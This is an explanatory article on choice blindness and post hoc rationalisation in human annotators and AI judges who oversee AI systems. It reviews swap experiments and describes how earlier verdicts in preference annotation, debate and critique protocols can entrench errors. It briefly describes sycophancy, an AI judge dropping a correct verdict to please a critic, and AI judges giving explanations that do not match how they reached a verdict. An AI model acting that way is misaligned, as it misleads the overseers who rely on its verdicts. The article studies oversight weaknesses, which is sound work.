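# Choice blindness and post hoc rationalisation in people and AI models that oversee AI

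## How overseers come to face their own earlier verdicts

Choice blindness is failing to notice that a choice presented as your own is not the one you made. Psychologists demonstrated it by asking people to choose between faces and then secretly swapping the faces. Most of the people then explained a choice they had not made. In post hoc rationalisation, which is more ordinary, a person who has already made a decision gives reasons that support it but did not lead to it. Both matter in AI oversight, where a person or an AI model (the overseer) judges AI outputs, and developers use those verdicts to train, correct or approve an AI system. A verdict is the judgement the overseer records, such as a choice between two answers, a score or a probability. In many oversight procedures, the overseer gives a verdict, sometimes gives reasons, and then judges again with the first verdict in view.

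### How verdicts train and check AI systems

In preference annotation, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers from a model and picks the better one. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that annotators are asked for comparisons because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Annotators often also rate how strongly they prefer the answer, for instance on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, but developers usually reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. The winning answer may still be wrong, because the annotator only has to judge it better than the other.

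Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, that is, a model that gives every answer a score. The standard recipe, which Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also follows, is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The formula includes only the choice, not how the annotator arrived at it, so a careful verdict carries the same weight as one that merely repeats an earlier verdict. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert warns that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on framing. Wu similarly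 objects that the usual pipeline treats one annotation per pair as enough, as though a different annotator or page layout would have produced the same preference.

AI judges, language models that compare, score or approve the outputs of AI systems, now do much of this work. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, one human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. AI feedback has become the default, although the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Early AI judges had to choose A or B immediately, but newer ones often write out their reasoning first. An AI judge remembers nothing outside its context window, the text it can read while it produces an answer, unless its developers add some form of storage.

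Debate is one proposed remedy for outputs that are too long or too specialised for the overseer to judge unaided. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The idea, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it, is that each debater narrows in on a flaw in the other's argument, then on a flaw within that, until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to settle. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state openly in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

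Critique-based oversight needs only one answer and some written criticism of it, which the overseer reads before judging or re-judging the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a similar arrangement, in which a critic argues about a proposed answer and a weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. Models can also criticise their own work. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic used for its early Claude models, the model repeatedly revised its answer against a written principle, and developers then trained it on the final version.

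### Where the earlier verdict comes back

Overseers can most easily miss that they are facing their own earlier verdicts when they annotate a conversation turn by turn. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked one and wrote the next message in response to it. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so by the last one the worker had already picked three of the assistant's earlier replies. These earlier verdicts look like ordinary assistant messages, but they also affect the rest of the conversation. Conversations drifted in a beneficial direction when workers picked the more helpful reply, and in a harmful one when the task was to pick the more harmful reply.

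Other annotation schemes bring workers back to their earlier verdicts in different ways. In *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, workers rate single turns and then the whole conversation, so they start the second task with their turn scores in memory. The final preference labels are based on aggregated scores, so an early misjudgement can affect the label even if the worker has forgotten it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators could edit the response they had just ranked first, or prompt the model to improve it. The resulting data ranks the edited version above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Only the chosen response gets this second round of work, even if the annotator chose it hastily.

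Overseers need not face their own earlier verdicts. Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) supplies the earlier turns as context and asks three to five independent annotators to compare the last replies, so the annotators have no earlier picks of their own to look back on. Having one person write the prompts and another judge the replies would also avoid the problem, but Lambert points out that this is hardly practical when the conversation has to continue in real time.

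Debate judges often give a verdict before the debate begins. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the judge reads the question, states a probability for each answer and adds any first thoughts. In each round, the judge then comments and updates the probabilities, until deciding to stop. The comments join the transcript, and the debaters can see the probabilities and adapt their arguments to them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked human judges for a true-or-false answer and a confidence rating, took them through three rounds of debate, and then asked for a final answer with a written justification. Sessions averaged about eleven minutes, short enough for most people to remember their first answer.

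An AI judge's earlier verdict can be pasted directly into its prompt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected an answer and a confidence rating from each judge before the debate. The prompt for a single AI judge's final decision includes the judge's first response under the heading "Your previously stated belief", along with an instruction to take that belief into account. The prompt for judges who vote as a panel omits the first response but still refers to a background belief that the experimenters assigned. The simplest alternative is to have the judge choose only after reading the finished transcript, as Khan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

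Overseers who score an output before reading a critique of it must weigh the critique against their own verdict, while those who read the critique first have no verdict to defend. A person remembers the earlier verdict and may also see it on the form. An AI judge that receives the critique as the next message in the same session has its first verdict in the context window, word for word, along with any reasons it gave. Wu also kept AI judges' first turns in context, but followed them with a remark about their choice instead of a critique. Opening a fresh context, a new session that contains the item but not the judge's earlier turns, removes the verdict from what the judge sees.

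### Four terms and one annotator

A hypothetical annotator compares two answers to the question of why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Answer A is short and gives the correct reason, that water boils at a lower temperature there. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but its explanation, that thin air carries heat away from the pot, is wrong. She picks A.

Choice blindness is the failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one is later shown as that choice. For example, an overseer chooses option A, the next page presents B as her choice, and she does not notice. Experimenters create the mismatch through misattribution, which means telling an overseer that it gave a verdict it did not give.

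Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one chose or did something. The annotator confabulates if, after the swap, she looks at B and says she chose it for its cooking tips. She can also confabulate without a swap, for example if she picked A because it was on the left but sincerely says she picked it for its clarity. Wu cites a 1977 case in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favoured the rightmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position.

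Post hoc rationalisation means finding reasons for a choice after making it, in order to justify it. Our annotator might pick A at a glance, then look up the physics because the form requires a reason, and write that A has the boiling point right. That is true and a good reason to prefer A, but it did not produce her choice. She also confabulates if she writes that the physics is why she chose A, but not if she writes that she has since checked the physics.

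Choice-supportive bias appears in an overseer's ratings. After picking answer A, she scores it higher, or trusts it more, than she would have if she had never chosen it. This can happen even if she remembers her choice perfectly and describes it accurately. To detect the bias, an experimenter must compare her ratings with those of people who read the same answers without choosing.

The terms also apply to AI judges, with one reservation. Whether a language model can be sincere is disputed, and an experiment on an AI judge can at most show that its explanation does not match how it reached the verdict.

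### The commitment loop

Suppose the annotator had picked B. She gives that verdict, justifies it, sees it again later, and then judges again, counting her first verdict as support for itself. This cycle is the commitment loop. A mistake survives it only if something goes wrong, or at least fails to go right, at each step.

The wrong verdict must first get past any checks, and there may be none if only one annotator judges each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the three annotations that agree most with one another, which tends to remove one annotator's slip but not a mistake that most annotators share, such as being swayed by B's length and politeness.

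For the error to survive, the annotator must then miss it while writing her justification. She is more likely to miss it if she sees only the answer she is recorded as choosing. The justification page in Wu's study showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one". She can praise B's friendly tone without looking at A again, but if the form made her check the physics, she might catch the error immediately. Some procedures ask for no reasons, so a mistake can pass straight to the next step. Some AI judges give their reasons before they choose, but those reasons may still not determine the choice.

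An earlier verdict summarises what the overseer saw at the time, so she can sensibly give it some weight if she has forgotten the details. But if she treats it as fresh evidence when she meets it again, she counts the same evidence twice. Suppose she began undecided, and B's confident tone made B seem three times as likely to be right as the alternative, which puts her at 75%. If she later counts "and I chose B" as new evidence of the same strength, she reaches 90%, though she has learned nothing more about the answers.

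The last condition is that no new evidence is strong enough to overturn the inflated verdict. A critique that favours A by a factor of five should lower her confidence in B from 75% to about 38%, and she would switch. If she starts at 90%, the same critique leaves her at 64%, and she keeps B. In a long conversation, the earlier mistake may also bias the new evidence. If the next question is whether an ordinary lid would solve the problem, a reply saying that the lid keeps the heat in fits with B, which is now part of the conversation. The correct reply (use a pressure cooker) seems unconnected to what came before.

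An overseer may stick to its verdict because the verdict is right, not because it is caught in the loop. A good judge keeps a right answer despite a bad critique. Giving it up to please the critic would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user against its own better judgement. An experimenter needs to know the right answer to tell stubbornness from sound judgement, and needs a comparable judge who never gave a first verdict to tell whether giving one made the difference.

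### Two different harms

In the pasta example where she picks B, the harm is that nobody corrects her wrong verdict. The reward model learns to score the worse answer higher, and later verdicts that rely on the first one look like independent confirmation. New evidence or another judge can correct the error.

In the version where she picks A and then defends B, her original verdict was right, and her click on A stays in the database unless the platform lets a later page overwrite it. Her false explanation doesn't affect a reward model trained on clicks alone, but it matters where developers also use the written reasons. *InterMT*, for example, collects a rationale, a critique and suggested improvements alongside the scores. Records can also go wrong for purely technical reasons. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI feedback. Correcting the ratings changed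 the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after release. An untouched copy of the original verdict helps in both cases because someone can check the later record against it, whereas asking the judges to think again would not have helped with the bug.

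## People who defend a choice they did not make

### The face experiment

The original experiment with swapped faces used a card trick. Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of black-and-white portraits of women and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and others could take as long as they liked.

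The experimenter asked for reasons after six of the choices, and had secretly swapped the faces in three of those six. Behind each visible card was a second card showing the other woman's face. When the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the hidden one across the table, while a moving sleeve covered the card the participant had chosen. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the face they had just rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

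The experimenters counted a swap as noticed at once if the participant gave any sign that something had gone wrong. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something like it could pick out the pictures they had found suspicious. If they picked a swapped picture, the experimenters counted that swap as noticed, even if they also picked pictures that had not been swapped.

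Excluding two people who saw through badly performed tricks left 354 swaps among the other 118 participants. They noticed 46 of these swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% by the most generous count. These are shares of swaps, not of people, although the two are sometimes confused in later papers. Unlimited time helped a little, but even participants who had it and saw two clearly different faces caught no more than 27% of the swaps at once.

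Before revealing the swap, the experimenters asked participants whether they would notice one in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would. An overseer's assurance that she would notice a wrong record of her own verdict is therefore poor evidence that she would.

Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices, using raters who did not know which were which. The raters found that explanations of swapped choices were no shorter or vaguer than those of real ones, and came with no more nervous laughter. The two sets also matched in emotion, certainty and how often people had no reason to offer. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

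Some reasons fitted only the face the participant was holding, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn, so these participants had retained at least something of their first choice. Many reasons were too general to assign to either face.

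Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up reasons for choices they did make, since they explain those choices in much the same way as choices they did not make. The similarity alone does not show this, because a true account and a false one can use the same words. Still, the confidence and detail of an annotator's written reasons do not show whether the annotator reached the verdict for those reasons.

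### Jam, morals and politics

The same research group then tested preferences based on more than a glance at a stranger's face. For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a stall in a supermarket and asked shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas. The shoppers then sampled their choice again and explained it. The jam came in double-ended jars, which the experimenters secretly turned over between the two tastings, according to the review *Magic on the Menu*. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or when one tea smelled of mango and the other of Pernod. An incentive did not help them notice, according to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

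People had a better chance of noticing a switch when it involved their opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies such as state surveillance of e-mail. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be banned from monitoring e-mail now appeared to strongly agree that it should be allowed to.

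Participants read three of their answers aloud and defended them, two of which the experimenters had reversed in this way. They caught 41% of the reversals immediately and just under half in all. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. The original opinions were fairly strong, as the average missed reversal moved the answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

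Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, reversed participants' overall political profiles shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left and right coalitions, then rated 12 policies on which the two disagreed. As they did so, the experimenter filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. The false sheet changed an average of 6.8 answers. Participants corrected 22% of the changed answers they had to explain, and 47% of participants corrected none. When the experimenter added up the score with them, 92% accepted a total that put them on the other side.

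They then marked their voting intention a second time. Among the 113 people with false answer sheets, the mark had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score, compared with 1.7 millimetres towards the true score among the 47 people whose answers the experimenter had not changed. One in ten switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other. The study's better-known figure, that 48% were open to switching sides, is weaker evidence of a change because it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik and colleagues, 2017) found no change in how people in Argentina meant to vote after their political answers were swapped.

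### Why people notice some swaps and miss others

In the moral survey, participants were more likely to catch a reversal when they had a firmer opinion on that item, meaning a rating further from the neutral midpoint. Part of this may be an artefact, because reversing an extreme rating changes it more (a 9 becomes a 1, while a 6 becomes a 4). People still missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Those who said they held strong moral views in general, or who called themselves politically engaged or certain, corrected no more answers than anyone else.

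Familiarity seems to matter too. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, cite an experiment in which children caught about 85% of swaps between well-known chocolate brands. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that making the choice more relevant to participants changed little. Preference annotators often choose between two fluent answers to a question they had never considered, which is more like choosing between strangers' faces than between familiar chocolate brands.

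Studies disagree on whether people miss more swaps when the options are similar. Johansson and colleagues found no difference in detection between pairs of similar and dissimilar faces, but Grassi and colleagues found that participants reported fewer swaps when the two women were about equally attractive. What people take in while choosing may matter more than how different the options are. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, matched sad and neutral pairs for similarity, yet participants noticed 34% of the swaps between neutral faces and only 18% of those between sad ones. Participants who mentioned fewer facial features in their explanations for the sad faces also tended to miss more of those swaps.

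In the moral survey, people who noticed a reversal said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the clipboard. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested what happens when people have reason to suspect the experimenter. They had 77 students do the face task on a computer. Between the first and second swaps, two groups saw a fake Windows error. An actor playing a researcher fixed it confidently for one group and admitted to the other that he was not really up to it. A third group saw no error. The second swap was reported by 44% of the students who had met the seemingly incompetent researcher, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error.

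The effect was gone by the next swap. In a second experiment, an actor in the waiting room praised or disparaged the laboratory. Of the students who heard it disparaged, 25% reported the first swap, compared with none of those who heard it praised. The difference was smaller in an online version with 442 people, which varied only the welcome message, and it again appeared only on the first swap. Detection stayed below 50% in every group in all three experiments.

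Marchant and colleagues explain this with a threshold. A swap produces a noisy feeling that something is off, and the person speaks up only if the feeling is strong enough. It must be stronger when people trust the experimenter than when the experimenter seems sloppy. Consistent with this, participants who expected incompetence also complained slightly more often about choices nobody had swapped (3.9% against 2.4% in the online experiment). The feeling of error can also be a false alarm. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement.

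People also become more alert to swaps after catching one. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face task on a computer in Singapore, where participants immediately reported 17% of the swaps. The more swaps a person had already reported, the more likely they were to report the next. Yet seven of the twelve people who reported a swap missed a later one, so catching one swap does not make someone reliable at checking a record of their own choices.

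Annotation workers normally have no reason to doubt the platform they use. If a page shows the wrong answer as a worker's choice, she will probably think she misremembered or misclicked before she suspects a database error.

### What the swap adds to Nisbett and Wilson

Before the card trick experiment, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. A person may be unaware of what influenced her, or know about it without realising that it influenced her. When asked for reasons, she works out what would plausibly lead a person to choose that way, and reports this as though she had observed it in herself.

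Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from comparing groups. In their study of identical stockings, position clearly influenced shoppers' choices overall, but about a quarter of shoppers would have picked the rightmost of the four pairs anyway, so nobody could show that a particular shopper's reason was false. Choice blindness experiments can show this for an individual, because the experimenter secretly swaps the option the participant chose for another. If a man chooses a photo of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman, and says he chose her for her dark hair, the experimenter knows that dark hair cannot have caused his choice. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as the experimental programme that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited paper had never received.

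But Nisbett and Wilson were concerned with the causes of a choice, while a swap first tests whether people keep track of what they chose. A participant might know why she liked the blonde woman, pay little attention to the card that slides towards her, and then describe whoever is on it. Her false reason proves that people can produce a convincing explanation without consulting the cause, but not that the cause was hidden from her when she chose. Philosophers dispute the older evidence too. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who use the stocking study to discredit introspection have not correctly identified what introspection is supposed to observe.

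### Noticing and staying silent

All these detection rates depend on participants saying that they noticed the swap. Moore and Haggard objected in 2006 that some might notice and keep quiet out of deference to the experimenter. Johansson had already told The Psychologist that interviews after the experiment ruled this out, and his group often cites participants' astonishment when they learn of the trick. In the moral survey, the experimenters also tried to make corrections easy by promising not to judge anyone's opinions and setting no time limit.

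Grassi and colleagues have produced the best evidence for the objection. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen, asked which was more beautiful, and then displayed the chosen photograph, except in eight of the 30 trials, when they displayed the other one. Participants looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. After the experiment, they learned about the swaps and tried to pick them out from a sheet showing all the pairs.

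Participants had reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and the ones they identified afterwards brought the total to 92%. Ten people had reported none during the task, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who had reported only some swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them.

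Results were more mixed with black-and-white faces, which the original experiment used. Another 23 people reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither reported nor recognised afterwards. Grassi and colleagues take the wider pupils as a sign that people noticed, but people may instead register a mismatch without becoming aware of it. Rieznik and colleagues proposed something like this for their Argentine voters, who were less confident about answers the experimenters had swapped, even when they did not notice the swap.

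Identifying swaps afterwards also has a weakness, which Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows about the trick can look at a pair, see which photograph she prefers, remember explaining the other one, and conclude that they were swapped, even if she noticed nothing at the time. The 92% is therefore an upper limit on what people noticed during the task.

Politeness alone cannot explain the silence either. In the first two experiments by Marchant and colleagues, one of the seven buttons for explaining a choice read "I chose the other card". Pressing it took no more effort than pressing "Eyes" and accused nobody to their face, but few students used it unless there was a bungling helper. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) tested autistic people, who tend to conform less to other people's opinions. The 18 autistic adults caught no more swaps than the 32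 non-autistic ones, even though the researcher had pointed out a box for saying that they had not meant to choose this face. However, the groups were small, and both caught so few swaps that the study could have missed a real difference.

Some people miss the swap. Others notice it but assume it is their own mistake or part of the procedure, and a few probably decide that the other option is just as good. The proportions vary with the material and the setting, so the 13% from the card trick should not be used as a general estimate of how often people know what they chose. The experiments by Grassi and colleagues are closer to annotation work than the card trick is, because a worker at a screen can always blame a mis-click.

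Whether someone missed a swap or noticed it and said nothing matters less to a developer who collects only the written answer. Eight of the ten participants who stayed silent in the photograph experiment said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. If they had been annotators, their explanations would have entered the dataset alongside those of people who had noticed nothing, and no reader could have told them apart. The same problem arises in Wu's experiment, which swapped AI responses instead of pictures. Strictly speaking, only those who missed the swap confabulated, because the others did not believe what they were saying.

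The difference also matters for repairing the procedure, because a button for reporting a wrong record helps only annotators who have noticed the error and are hesitating to report it.

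## How a stated choice shapes the next judgement

The Swedish voters who received a false answer sheet shifted their voting intention towards its answers within minutes. For AI oversight, that shift may matter more than the false explanations, because an overseer usually goes on to make more judgements. Psychologists have since studied several further judgements people make after a swap, and have found similar shifts after choices that had no basis.

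### Choosing again after a swap

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, but asked them to choose from the same pairs twice. Participants first chose between the faces in 15 pairs and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. They rated the faces in those six pairs out of ten, chose again from all 15 pairs without any swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

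Participants who had received the face they chose picked it again 93% of the time. After a swap, participants returned to their original choice 57% of the time. Those who had not noticed the swap did so only 44% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first turned down. In the final ratings, the face participants originally chose led the other by 1.2 points without a swap, but by only 0.2 points after one.

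Familiarity might explain part of this, because a participant who explains a swapped choice spends several extra seconds looking at the face she rejected. In a second experiment, 20 people held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for another 20 people who explained swapped choices. Looking longer may have had a small effect, since people who held the face they had chosen kept to it 88% of the time. But this 10-point gap could be chance in such a small group.

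Another objection, from Taya and colleagues, is that participants in the first experiment always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Anyone who wanted to save effort could give that face the higher mark, and that mark could influence later ratings. But this cannot explain the second experiment, in which the swaps still changed people's choices even though nobody rated anything.

In a study in Singapore, Taya and colleagues had participants rate all the faces about six minutes after the choices, one at a time and in random order. When participants had not been asked to explain a choice, they rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations higher than the rejected one. The difference was 0.91 when they had explained a real choice and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one.

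The increase from 0.68 to 0.91 is relevant to ordinary annotators because it involved no deception. Participants chose a face, looked at it again while they typed their reasons, and then preferred it more strongly. But the effect did not last. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, all three leads were between 0.54 and 0.58.

### Political opinions a week later

Political opinions shifted for longer in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). In the study, 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, after the software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out their positions,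 while the other half also explained them. Participants could press a button to change any answer, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones.

Participants then answered the same questions on paper, a few minutes later and again after about a week. When they had accepted a false answer, their new answer was on the false side of the scale 73% of the time within minutes and 41% a week later. Only 11% and 12% of the answers the software had not changed crossed the midpoint. A second experiment with 232 people gave similar results for accepted false answers, 67% and then 47%.

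These percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer when they were less sure of their opinion, and such opinions may change easily anyway. Counting all the altered answers, including those participants corrected, is fairer because the software altered answers at random. By that measure, opinions moved 12 to 13 points towards the false answer on a 100-point scale within minutes, and a week later they were still 5 to 7 points from where they began.

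Strandberg and colleagues also report that giving reasons made the change larger. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it moved about 10 points further than those who only read it out, although how long they talked made no measurable difference. But this comparison may also be unfair, because participants who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the false answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). The answers they still accepted may therefore have been ones they cared less about. Across all the false answers, whether accepted or corrected, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which could be chance.

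If both tendencies are real, a form that asks annotators for reasons would help some of them notice that their choice was recorded incorrectly and make the others more committed to the incorrect record.

### Ratings that spread apart without any change of mind

Psychologists claimed that choosing changes preferences long before the first choice blindness experiments with swapped photographs. In the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. For half a century, most researchers took this as evidence that the choice had changed what people liked.

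Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern will appear even if choosing doesn't change what people like. Ratings are noisy, so a person who gives two posters the same mark may still like one of them more. Her choice reveals which one, and she is likely to rate it higher the second time.

Suppose 100 people all rate posters A and B at 5 out of 10. Half of them really value A at 6 and B at 4, and the other half the reverse, but random errors in the first ratings hid the difference. Eighty people then choose the poster they really prefer, and 20 choose the other one. If the second ratings match people's real values on average, the chosen poster now leads by 2 points for 80 people and trails by 2 points for 20:

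0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 points

The first ratings showed no gap between the posters. An experimenter could easily conclude that choosing had moved the ratings 1.2 points apart, although nobody's opinion of either poster had changed.

Chen and Risen tested their argument by moving the choice to the end. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. When students chose after the first ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places apart. When they chose after the second ranking, the prints had already moved 1.75 places apart before they chose. In a second study, 100 people expected to take the chosen print home, and the corresponding figures were 1.94 and 0.94. Choosing may have caused the remaining difference of one place, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06).

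Studies of overseers can run into the same problem. If annotators who picked answer A later give it a higher score, they may have thought A was better both times, without the first verdict influencing the second.

One way to avoid the problem is to make sure the choice reveals nothing about what people prefer. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference*, told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick the one they preferred. The screen actually showed strings of symbols. After each pick, the computer displayed two destinations, usually ones the participant had rated equally, with a star above the supposed choice. Participants then rated the starred destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the others did not change. In two further groups, the computer openly made the choice,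 and ratings of both the chosen and the unchosen destinations stayed the same.

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) reports a similar effect for blind choices of faces. Ratings rose when people were asked to pick the face they preferred, but not when other groups were asked to pick the face they liked less or the rounder one. The effect may therefore depend on the instruction, and preference annotators usually get one like the first, since they are asked which answer is better. In another experiment, ratings still rose after the experimenters told participants that their choices had been random, so telling an overseer that her first verdict was arbitrary may not remove its influence.

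The objection doesn't apply to swap experiments either, because the experimenter decides which face to present as the participant's choice. Johansson and colleagues checked this by grouping the results by whether people had been handed the left or right face, regardless of which one they had picked. People tended to prefer the face they had been handed, both when they chose again and when they rated the faces. However, the objection does apply to results that count only unnoticed swaps, such as the 44% figure above, because people may miss a swap when they had little preference to begin with.

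A third solution is to use people who choose last as a control group, as Chen and Risen did. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four studies that used either this method or blind choices, and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of conventional studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman), a later meta-analysis of designs without the flaw, also concluded that the effect is real. Johansson and colleagues reported an effect of 0.73 in the final ratings, but they calculated it from 240 separate choices by 40 people, so it is not directly comparable. Choosing seems to change preferences, but by much less than the older experiments suggested.

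### Arbitrary prices that stay consistent

A numerical first judgement can also influence later ones. In one experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), people turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy a product for that much, and then stated the most they would pay. People with higher digits were willing to pay more.

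A person might offer too much for an ordinary bottle of wine because of her social security number, but she would still offer more for a better bottle. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent relative values coherent arbitrariness, and report that experience with a product did not reduce it. The MIT Media Lab's project description *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* proposes that preferences are easy to influence until someone makes an initial decision, and largely fixed afterwards.

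An annotator who scores AI answers might do something similar. If she gives the first answer 7 out of 10 for no good reason, she may then sensibly give a better answer 8 and a worse one 5. Her scores would pass a consistency check even if they were all two points too high. The error would do little harm if developers only compared her scores with each other, but it would matter if they combined her scores with another annotator's or approved every answer above 6.

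Later attempts to reproduce the price effect have had mixed results:

- Maniadis, Levine and Fudenberg (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries.
- Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated parts of the original study and found some effect, about half the original size according to the blog post *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015).
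- Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and found no effect in a large sample.

Not everyone accepts that the replications failed. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, argued that the results in *One swallow doesn't make a summer* were entirely consistent with the original study. The wine experiment is harder to dismiss, because its sample was large and a social security number is as obviously irrelevant as a random price. Arbitrary numbers influence answers to factual questions much more reliably than they influence what people will pay. Scoring an AI answer is partly a factual question and partly a matter of taste, so the price experiments are a poor guide to how large the effect on scores would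 be.

### Giving more weight to evidence that agrees

Experiments on perception can show whether a first choice makes later judgements less accurate, which experiments on preferences cannot do because there is no correct answer to which face is prettier. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) showed people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. When people then indicated the exact direction, they placed it too far from the line, on the side they had just chosen.

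This bias may arise when people prepare to answer the first question, even if no answer is stated. Jazayeri and Movshon suggest that, to tell the two sides apart, the brain relies most on neurons that respond to directions well away from the line. It then uses the same signals to estimate the exact direction, which would distort the second answer.

Talluri and colleagues (2018) tested how a decision affects the use of later evidence. Participants judged the direction of one cloud of dots, watched a second cloud, and then estimated the average direction of the two. The second cloud influenced their estimates more when it agreed with their first decision than when it contradicted that decision.

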